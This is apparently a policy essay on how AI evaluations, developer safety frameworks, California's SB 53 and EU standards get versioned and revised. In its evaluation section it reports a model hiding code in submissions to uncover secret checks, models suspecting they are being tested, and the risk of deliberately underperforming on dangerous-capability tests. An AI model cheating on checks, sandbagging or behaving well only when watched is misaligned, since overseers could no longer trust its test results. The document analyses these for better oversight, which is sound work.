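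Google used a simpler method with Entrust. On 27 June 2024 it announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates later that year, citing six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. In September it changed the starting date to 12 November, to match a major Chrome release. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) explained how administrators could simulate the change beforehand. Existing certificates kept working until they expired, so the change did not immediately break any sites. But Chrome went on accepting certificates from an authority it no longer trusted, possibly for another 13 months. If certificates were limited to 47 days, they would all have expired within seven weeks.

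### Four companies with the last word

This system gives a few companies great power. Only four browser makers voted in 2025, and any one of the larger ones can impose a rule that the Forum has rejected, as Apple did. Google also runs a certificate authority, so it has power over its competitors. A rule that one company makes may also be less clear than one that went through a ballot. In May 2020 an employee of an Italian certificate authority complained that Apple planned to treat longer-lived certificates as a breach of its policy but had not said so in its public notice (Santoni (2020), in *Upcoming limits on trusted certificates*).

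Still, the authorities' voting record is a strong argument for having a gatekeeper. Authorities earn money from website owners, who want convenience, while the people at risk from bad certificates pay them nothing and have no vote. Left to themselves, the authorities would have kept 825-day certificates after 2019. Browser makers at least lose users if their browsers are unsafe or block too many working sites, which discourages them from using their power carelessly. The public debates over Symantec and Worldpay gave outsiders a chance to object, even though the browser makers made the final decisions.

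Browser enforcement doesn't guarantee that certificate authorities follow the rules. The Baseline Requirements have always required authorities to revoke certificates within 24 hours in some serious cases, but according to the 2025 ballot, revocation often does not happen on time. Authorities are reluctant to cut off customers who can't replace a certificate that fast, and removing an authority from every browser is a very heavy penalty for being a few days late. Since December 2025, authorities have had to declare in their practice statements, which describe how they operate, that they have and test a plan for revoking many certificates at once. An AI safety standard whose only penalty was a ban on releasing the model could be similarly hard to enforce against small violations.

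## AI evaluations: what happens to a test between versions

Browser makers can enforce certificate rules partly because a program can check whether each certificate follows them. AI models are harder to check, so a safety standard has to rely on an evaluation, which may stop being informative while the standard is still in force.

An evaluation is a kind of specification, made up of a set of tasks, instructions for running a model on them and a rule for scoring the answers. Changing any of these can change a model's score even if the model stays the same, so some organisations that maintain evaluations number the versions of their tests.

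### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests from ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation. Its designers look for problems that people find easy and AI models find hard. In version 1, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

| Version | Launched | What the model has to do | Early score (%) | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 (%) |
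|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2019 | Solve grid puzzles | 0 (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5 |
| 2 | March 2025 | Solve harder grid puzzles | 3 (o3, May 2025) | 95.8 |
| 3 | March 2026 | Play unfamiliar games | Under 1 (March 2026) | 100 or 70.3, depending on the setup |

Version 2 kept the grids but left out puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of rules. It also had a better human comparison. Two people had tried version 1's private questions, scoring 97 and 98 percent. For version 2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two to ten members of the public attempted each task, and that the test included only tasks that at least two people solved.

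Version 3 replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The model has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the test also measures how many actions the model needs. The test compares this number with the median for people who completed the same level in a trial with about 500 members of the public.

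The results ARC Prize lists for June to November 2026 show why it needed new versions. Ten models each score 98.5 percent on version 1. Of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 89.2 percent on version 2 and 35 percent on version 3, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 95.8 and 100 percent. This comparison is possible because ARC Prize also runs every new model on the old versions.

Version 3 didn't last long either. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on it in September 2026, less than six months after the test's launch. If an ISO committee had proposed a standard based on version 3 in March, it would still have been drafting it. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score would not prove human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

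### One model, two scores

In July 2026 OpenAI complained, in effect, that ARC Prize was testing its models under the wrong conditions. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condense long conversations.

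ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that in the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. ARC Prize then added a second setup, the "Provider Adapter", which lets a model use the memory features its developer built for it. With these features, GPT-6 Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, because the standard setup compares models under equal conditions and the adapted one shows how well a model does with its own tools.

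The choice of setup can change which model comes first. In ARC Prize's summary of results, GPT-6.2 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 100 percent to 97.7. On the standard setup, Fable leads by 79 percent to 70.3, according to figures in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup also ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and it did better with none than with a little.

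A standard that names only "ARC-AGI-3" would leave the result largely undefined, because a model's score depends on the test setup. When setups give different scores on a test of dangerous capabilities, the higher score is usually the relevant one, because people who want to misuse a model will look for settings that work. But if a standard let every developer choose its own setup, some might choose a weak one. The standard could require both a result from one fixed setup, for comparison, and the best result that testers can get.

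### How METR revised its time horizon

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a non-profit research group, measures how long a task an AI model can complete on its own. METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and security, and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes them much sooner.

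The first version came out in March 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the changes made the following January. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and altered 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or a model could easily cheat. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which 102 were unchanged. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest.

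The table gives time horizons in minutes for some of the models that METR tested on both versions.

| Model | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new estimates for all these models except the second GPT-4 stayed within METR's earlier margins of error, which were very wide. But the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so progress looked faster. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It accepted a small change in what it was measuring in return for a better test.

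METR retested only 14 of the 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available, some needed different software, and some had been far behind the frontier even when they were released. For the trend since 2019, it combined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new estimates for later models. The doubling time stayed at 196 days. However, the estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell by a third or more on the new tasks. If the estimates for the three earlier models would have fallen too, the real doubling time is shorter.

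METR also switched to different software for running the tests, and it checked this change more carefully by running five models on the old tasks with both programs. GPT-4o's horizon fell by 35 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34 percent, but the changes had no consistent direction, and three models tested on the new tasks hardly differed between programs. These extra runs let METR conclude that most of the change between versions came from the tasks and from chance.

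### A version number that missed a change

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent and those for earlier models by less (METR, 2026). METR noted the date in its public log but kept the version number at 1.1. Two figures for the same model can therefore carry the same version number and differ by up to a fifth. Under 3GPP's system, the correction would have changed the second or third part of the number.

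People easily confuse the versions. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months as the doubling time in METR's original plot. The original figure was seven months, and four months fits the later version, counted from 2023. METR's own results page also mixed versions. It listed version 1.1 as current, but an answer further down gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which is roughly the old estimate, instead of the new 3 hours 34 minutes.

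By then the test was also running out of hard tasks. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR (2026) described the model hiding code in its submissions to find out what was in a secret set of checks. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 that autumn, it relied mainly on a different task, a race to train a small language model, and on information from the developer, Anthropic (METR, 2026).

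METR published a larger update in November, under a title that describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America, it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks probably come closer to real research, but their scores depend on the marker's opinion, so two laboratories could give the same model different results.

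Outside analysts have found the trend in METR's time horizons more dependable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, so an eight-hour horizon could really be anywhere from about three and a half to eighteen hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. I would not expect a legal threshold set at an exact number of hours to hold up well, at least with present measurements.

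### AILuminate and its moving yardstick

Unlike ARC-AGI and the time horizon, which measure ability, AILuminate measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer. It comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for benchmarks of computing speed. MLCommons released version 0.5 in April 2024 as a trial and warned people not to use it to judge whether a system was safe. Version 1.0 followed that December, and version 1.1 added French in February 2025.

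In version 1.0 of the test, testers send a chatbot about 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. A fixed group of AI models judges whether each answer breaks a written standard. Developers can practise on a similar number of published prompts. The categories and the AI judges changed after version 0.5, so nobody can convert a version 0.5 result into a version 1.0 result.

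Most of the grades depend on a comparison with reference models. A chatbot gets "Good" if its rate of harmful answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times theirs, and "Fair" if it is above that but no more than 3 times theirs. If the reference models give harmful answers to 2 percent of prompts, a chatbot that does so for 1.5 percent is "Good". If a later version of the test used safer reference models with a rate of 0.8 percent, the same chatbot would be only "Fair". Changing the reference models is a convenient way to raise the standard as the industry improves, but a grade means little unless the certificate gives the version.

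### Why a test can't just stay frozen

A fixed test makes it possible to compare this year's model with last year's, but scores approach the maximum as models improve. Its questions also leak into training data, for instance when somebody posts them online and a developer later collects the page. Even a developer who never sees the questions can keep whichever training methods raise the score.

Phone makers can study their conformance tests freely with little harm, because the tests cover particular things a phone has to do on a network, and an engineer who works through them improves the phone. An AI evaluation, by contrast, covers only a small sample of what people might ask a model to do. A model that has learned the sample may be no better, or no safer, on everything else.

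The usual defence is to keep some questions secret. ARC Prize reports leading scores only on two restricted sets, one "semi-private" and one fully private. Commercial models answer the semi-private questions on their developers' servers, where somebody could in theory record them, a risk the fully private set avoids. METR also uses private tasks, and when it tests an open model through an outside company, that company must not keep the data. But outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes, and METR later altered or removed 68 of its first 170 tasks. A standards body that relied on secret questions would need independent reviewers with access to them.

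UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a compromise that Canada's AI safety institute suggests in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*. Under this compromise, evaluators would be open about their purpose and methods but withhold details that could help an attacker or contaminate a test.

Another defence is to replace some of the questions at regular intervals. If a suite has 200 questions and its maintainers replace 50 each year, the other 150 appear in both versions and can be used to compare them. The maintainers can also give the new questions to an old model. If it got 80 percent of the retired questions right and gets 60 percent of the new ones, the new ones are harder, and the maintainers can adjust for that when they compare scores. This works only while somebody can still run the old model. Developers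 often withdraw models, so a standard could require them to keep a few available to testers.

### When a model suspects a test

New questions don't help if a model behaves differently whenever it thinks somebody is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that in nearly all cases in an alignment test, a pre-release version of one leading model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

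If a model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, passing is weak evidence of what it will do for a customer, though suspicion alone does not prove that it would have behaved worse otherwise. In a test of dangerous skills, a model might also hold back on purpose, which would make a low score misleading. A high score is harder to fake, provided the testers have ruled out cheating.

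Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and made them run more cleanly during it. Researchers exposed this by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, which mostly belong to the developer.

### What the AI institutes agreed on

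In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes issued its first guidance on running evaluations. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is intended for outside evaluators and organisations that assess models for governments and businesses.

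NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), named after the network's new initials, tells evaluators to decide what they want to measure before they choose a test, and to check whether the test is saturated or contaminated. Much of the rest is about keeping the work reproducible:

- Evaluators should try out prompts and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, 70 to 80 percent of the questions go to tuning and 20 to 30 percent to the final test.
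- Each evaluation should have a three-part version number, for a major redesign, a smaller change and a bug fix.
- Evaluators should keep full logs and record the exact model, the company that served it, the settings and whether its safeguards were on.
- If a model writes that it may be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it affects the result. They should not assume that a model that writes nothing is unaware.

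The guidance also addresses the question on which OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed. It recommends scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best.

The version numbers would have made METR's March correction visible, as a change from 1.1.0 to 1.1.1, but they would not have shown how much a change mattered. METR's January revision could pass for a smaller change under this scheme, even though it raised GPT-5's estimate by 55 percent. A list of old models retested on the new version would be more useful to readers than the version number alone.

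The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, studies of how much a model helps a person do something harmful, tests of how a model tends to behave, and how to interpret results. These topics are much of what a frontier safety standard would need. UK AISI expects the network to turn to agents next. In an earlier post, UK AISI wrote that evaluators had not yet settled how to test complete AI systems, as opposed to the models inside them.

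### How much an audit can establish

A test result also depends on what the evaluator was allowed to see. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

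OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 before METR approved the final text. METR disclosed both arrangements. These arrangements don't show that either company changed a conclusion, but readers would want to know about them when deciding how much to rely on the results.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. An auditor would write down the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when one of them stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. They combine this with regular in-depth audits, reviews after serious incidents and automatic monitoring of things that change quickly. A fixed expiry date, like those on web certificates, would be simpler to check, but a model can change the day after an audit,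 so a standard could use both kinds of expiry.

### Parts that could serve as conformance tests now

The network's record-keeping rules are probably the easiest to turn into conformance tests. An auditor can check whether an evaluator kept the final questions separate, recorded the settings and labelled the version, and two auditors should reach the same answer. These checks would assess the evaluator, though, and a careful evaluator can still use a poor test of the AI.

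The closest match to phone certification for AI models is a test like AILuminate, which has hidden prompts, fixed judges and a published limit. A certificate could state that a chatbot stayed below a certain rate of harmful answers on a named version of the test. It would apply to the kinds of request in the test and would not show that the chatbot could resist a determined attacker.

A standard might require stronger safeguards from any developer whose model scores above a set level on automated tests of dangerous skills, using the best result testers can obtain. A lower score should not exempt the model, because the testers may have chosen poor settings or the model may have held back. A committee could already require developers to test agents, to study how much a model helps people cause harm, and to publish their methods, but setting a pass mark for either would be premature.

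## Developers' safety frameworks: versions that their authors can rewrite

The leading AI companies decide how to respond to what testers report about their models, under safety frameworks that they wrote themselves. These frameworks look rather like technical standards, with version numbers, effective dates and sometimes change logs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve of them. All twelve provided for updates, but only eight gave conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

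### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

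The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists eight revisions since then. The table sorts the main changes in six of them by whether they tightened or loosened Anthropic's commitments.

| Version | In force from | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests after six months of improvements instead of three; fewer tests and safeguards fixed in advance |
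| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | No promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | – | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Regular risk reports and a public roadmap | Required safeguards no longer unconditional |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trustees can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | – |
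| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Fewer employees must see full reports |

Version 3.1 mostly clarified the text. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and it is hard to say whether the new wording is stricter. Five of the nine versions came out between February and July 2026. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

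Anthropic doubled the testing interval in version 2.0 after missing a deadline. When it reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished its latest tests three days late. It explained that the short interval had led to rushed work and left its staff too little time to improve their methods. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but Anthropic itself judged the lapse harmless and extended its own deadline. Worldpay, by contrast, had to ask browser makers publicly for an exception when it still needed SHA-1 certificates after the deadline.

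Version 2.0 also stopped naming the tests in advance, because Anthropic's most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. Version 3.0 went further and dropped the lists of controls for future models. The company now has to make a strong argument that a model is safe, using whatever evidence is available. An argument doesn't saturate the way a test does, but Anthropic acknowledges that experts can disagree about whether it is strong enough.

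### From a promise to a conditional promise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if either the model was far enough below the next capability threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

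Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. The earlier policy wasn't entirely unconditional, since a footnote in version 2.0 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

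Anthropic still promises to delay a sufficiently advanced model in two cases:

- It clearly leads the field and cannot yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- Every competitor with such a model can make that case, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

Both promises require Anthropic to know a lot about its competitors' models. The collective action argument also supports a common standard, because a company that would accept a safeguard if its rivals did needs someone who can require all of them to adopt it. Anthropic itself thinks third parties should decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

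In exchange, version 3.0 introduced more regular reporting. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and what it is doing about them. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If it concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, even though the model has not been released publicly.

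The new roadmap sets safety goals with target dates, though Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. In February 2026, for example, the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to become at least as good at finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of five months of outside testing. A public date gives staff a reason to finish the work, but Anthropic itself chose this goal, set the date and judged the result.

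### A threshold that is hard to define

The threshold for automated AI research shows why a developer might need to revise its framework often. Such automation could make AI improve much faster, so Anthropic wants stronger protections in place before it happens. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

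One way to cross the new threshold is for AI to double the rate of progress. Readers pointed out that this could mean either faster progress in AI capabilities or more productive researchers, and version 3.1 specified progress in capabilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

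Version 3.4 also covered the case in which AI tools keep progress at its old rate when it would otherwise have slowed sharply. AI would be doing much of the work, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because progress would not be accelerating. The distinction is reasonable if the worry is runaway acceleration. But it also removes one way a model could have triggered stronger requirements, and Anthropic made that decision about requirements it would have had to meet itself.

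### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. The first version allowed OpenAI to release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. Version 2 kept two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category under the framework.

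Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, version 2.0 in February 2025 and version 3.0 that September. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion as a risk category from its own framework. The two risks overlap considerably, so a model that is very good at manipulating people could reach a threshold in Google DeepMind's framework that has no counterpart in OpenAI's.

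OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments depend on competitors before Anthropic's rewrite. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and stayed more protective than that developer. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

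All three companies at least measure some weapons risks against a fixed point in the past. According to METR, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares the expected harm with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. If the companies compared each new model with last year's models instead, each might add too little risk to cross the threshold.

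### Changing the rule before a launch

At 3GPP, any member can propose a change to a frozen release, but competing companies have to approve it, and it can't add new functions. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety framework propose changes to the framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board. Anthropic publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It does publish marked-up copies and reasons for most changes, much like the marked pages and cover sheet of a 3GPP change request.

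A developer can judge a model under a rule it has just rewritten. On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the security standard for the company's next level of safeguards. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not require protection against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The new version extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

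Anthropic argued that, for this weapons threat, someone tricking the model into answering was more likely than an employee stealing it. That may be correct, but outsiders had about a week to examine the argument. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists thresholds for AI research and new weapons revised since the previous report. A developer could reduce suspicion about such changes by assessing each model under both the old and new versions of its framework for one cycle, much as METR ran old models on its new tasks.

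Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, charges in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that within two years the three leading developers all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them, and that no outside rule stopped them. ARI gives no examples for individual companies, and it is campaigning for a binding federal law. The version histories support the claim that developers retreated from their promises or found ways around them, since all three now make some commitments depend on their rivals, but they don't show bad faith. Some of the old rules were impractical, and a developer that could never revise its framework would probably write a vaguer one.

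### What California's law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves the choice of thresholds and safeguards to them. It also sets some rules for keeping the framework current:

- The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate.
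- If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
- The framework must describe what would trigger an update.

A large developer that ignores its published framework now risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large, so publicity may matter more than the fine. The law still lets a developer loosen its framework, release a model under the new text and explain the change a few weeks later.

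Anthropic handles SB 53's requirements in a separate compliance framework, so a change to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not trigger the law's duty to publish a justification.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. Acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, and acting too late could leave people unprotected. The law therefore lets companies design their own practices but requires them to disclose evidence, which government bodies can check and lawmakers can use later. ARI objects that no law yet requires a developer's practices to be adequate, and it wants Congress to set that minimum.

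After a year, much of the checking is still not in place. The Carnegie report treats basic questions about how to implement such rules as open, including which companies they should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. According to the report, California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

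New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

### The models that 10^26 leaves out

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later training the developer does on the same model. The threshold goes back to a US executive order of October 2023, when no publicly known model was thought to have used that many. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25.

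A frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to the developer's frontier models, as these hypothetical cases show.

| Developer | Annual revenue | Operations used in training | Must its framework cover the model? | Must it publish a report on the model and report incidents? |
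|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first model | $2 billion | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| A, second model | $2 billion | 8 × 10^25 | No | No |
| B | $2 billion | 9 × 10^25 | No | No |
| C | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes |

These duties don't apply to Developer A's second model, even if it is more capable than the first. If A used another 3 × 10^25 operations to train it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the law would cover it. If A instead trained a small new model on the large one's answers, the law would not expressly count the operations used to train the large one. Developer B has no frontier model, so the law doesn't apply to it at all, however capable its model is. A does have some duties as a company, such as not punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger.

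These gaps mattered in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter there guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer, but SB 53 does not require its framework to cover most of this year's Claude models. Anthropic's own policy is broader, since its Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model.

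*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that relying on the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. That would follow if the models involved were below the threshold, because SB 53 requires incident reports only for frontier models.

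Anthropic supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, although it expects the change to affect it more than most other developers because it thinks it trains models more efficiently. A lower threshold would help for a while. But if the computation needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years, and the new threshold would have the same problem as the old one.

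McCandlish also wants rules to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research. This is difficult because a company can estimate its computation before training starts but finds out what the model can do only afterwards. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that developers use it to set limits they would not cross until they could monitor their models better. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't cover the second stage, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

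SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether companies can tell in advance if the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this, which favours a simple numerical threshold. The legislature would have to pass a bill to change the definitions. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than two years after the state adopted the threshold. An urgent bill can take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

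## The European Union: standards and a code that the law refers to

California requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act sets the duties in law and leaves much of the technical detail to separate documents, which can change without new legislation. European standards provide the detail for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. A code of practice provides it for general-purpose models, which include frontier AI, because nobody has written standards for them yet.

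### What a company gains by following a standard

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can ask the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised standard" in support of a law. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must assume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence that it doesn't. A company may comply another way, but then it must show that its method is good enough.

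The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) asks for AI standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. Each standard must have an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, because following the standard creates a presumption of compliance with only those articles. Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows the only AI standard cited so far, which covers quality management. The law presumes that the company's internal procedures comply, but the company still has to prove that its training data and the software's accuracy are adequate.

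### Two missed deadlines and a change in the law

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the committee began work while lawmakers were still changing the text. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission replaced the request with one that matched the final law and set a new deadline of 31 August, only ten weeks away, which CEN and CENELEC also missed.

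Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points to the size and diversity of the committee and the consensus it has to reach. He adds that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no state of the art. A committee usually writes down what good engineers already do, but this one had to work some of that out first. A standard for frontier AI would have the same problem, probably a worse one.

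CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two bodies took in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which countries vote and comment, could skip the separate final vote, and some comments would wait for the next version. The bodies aimed to have the standards available by the end of 2026. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Smith describes heated debates among the hundreds of experts over working methods and who could take part.

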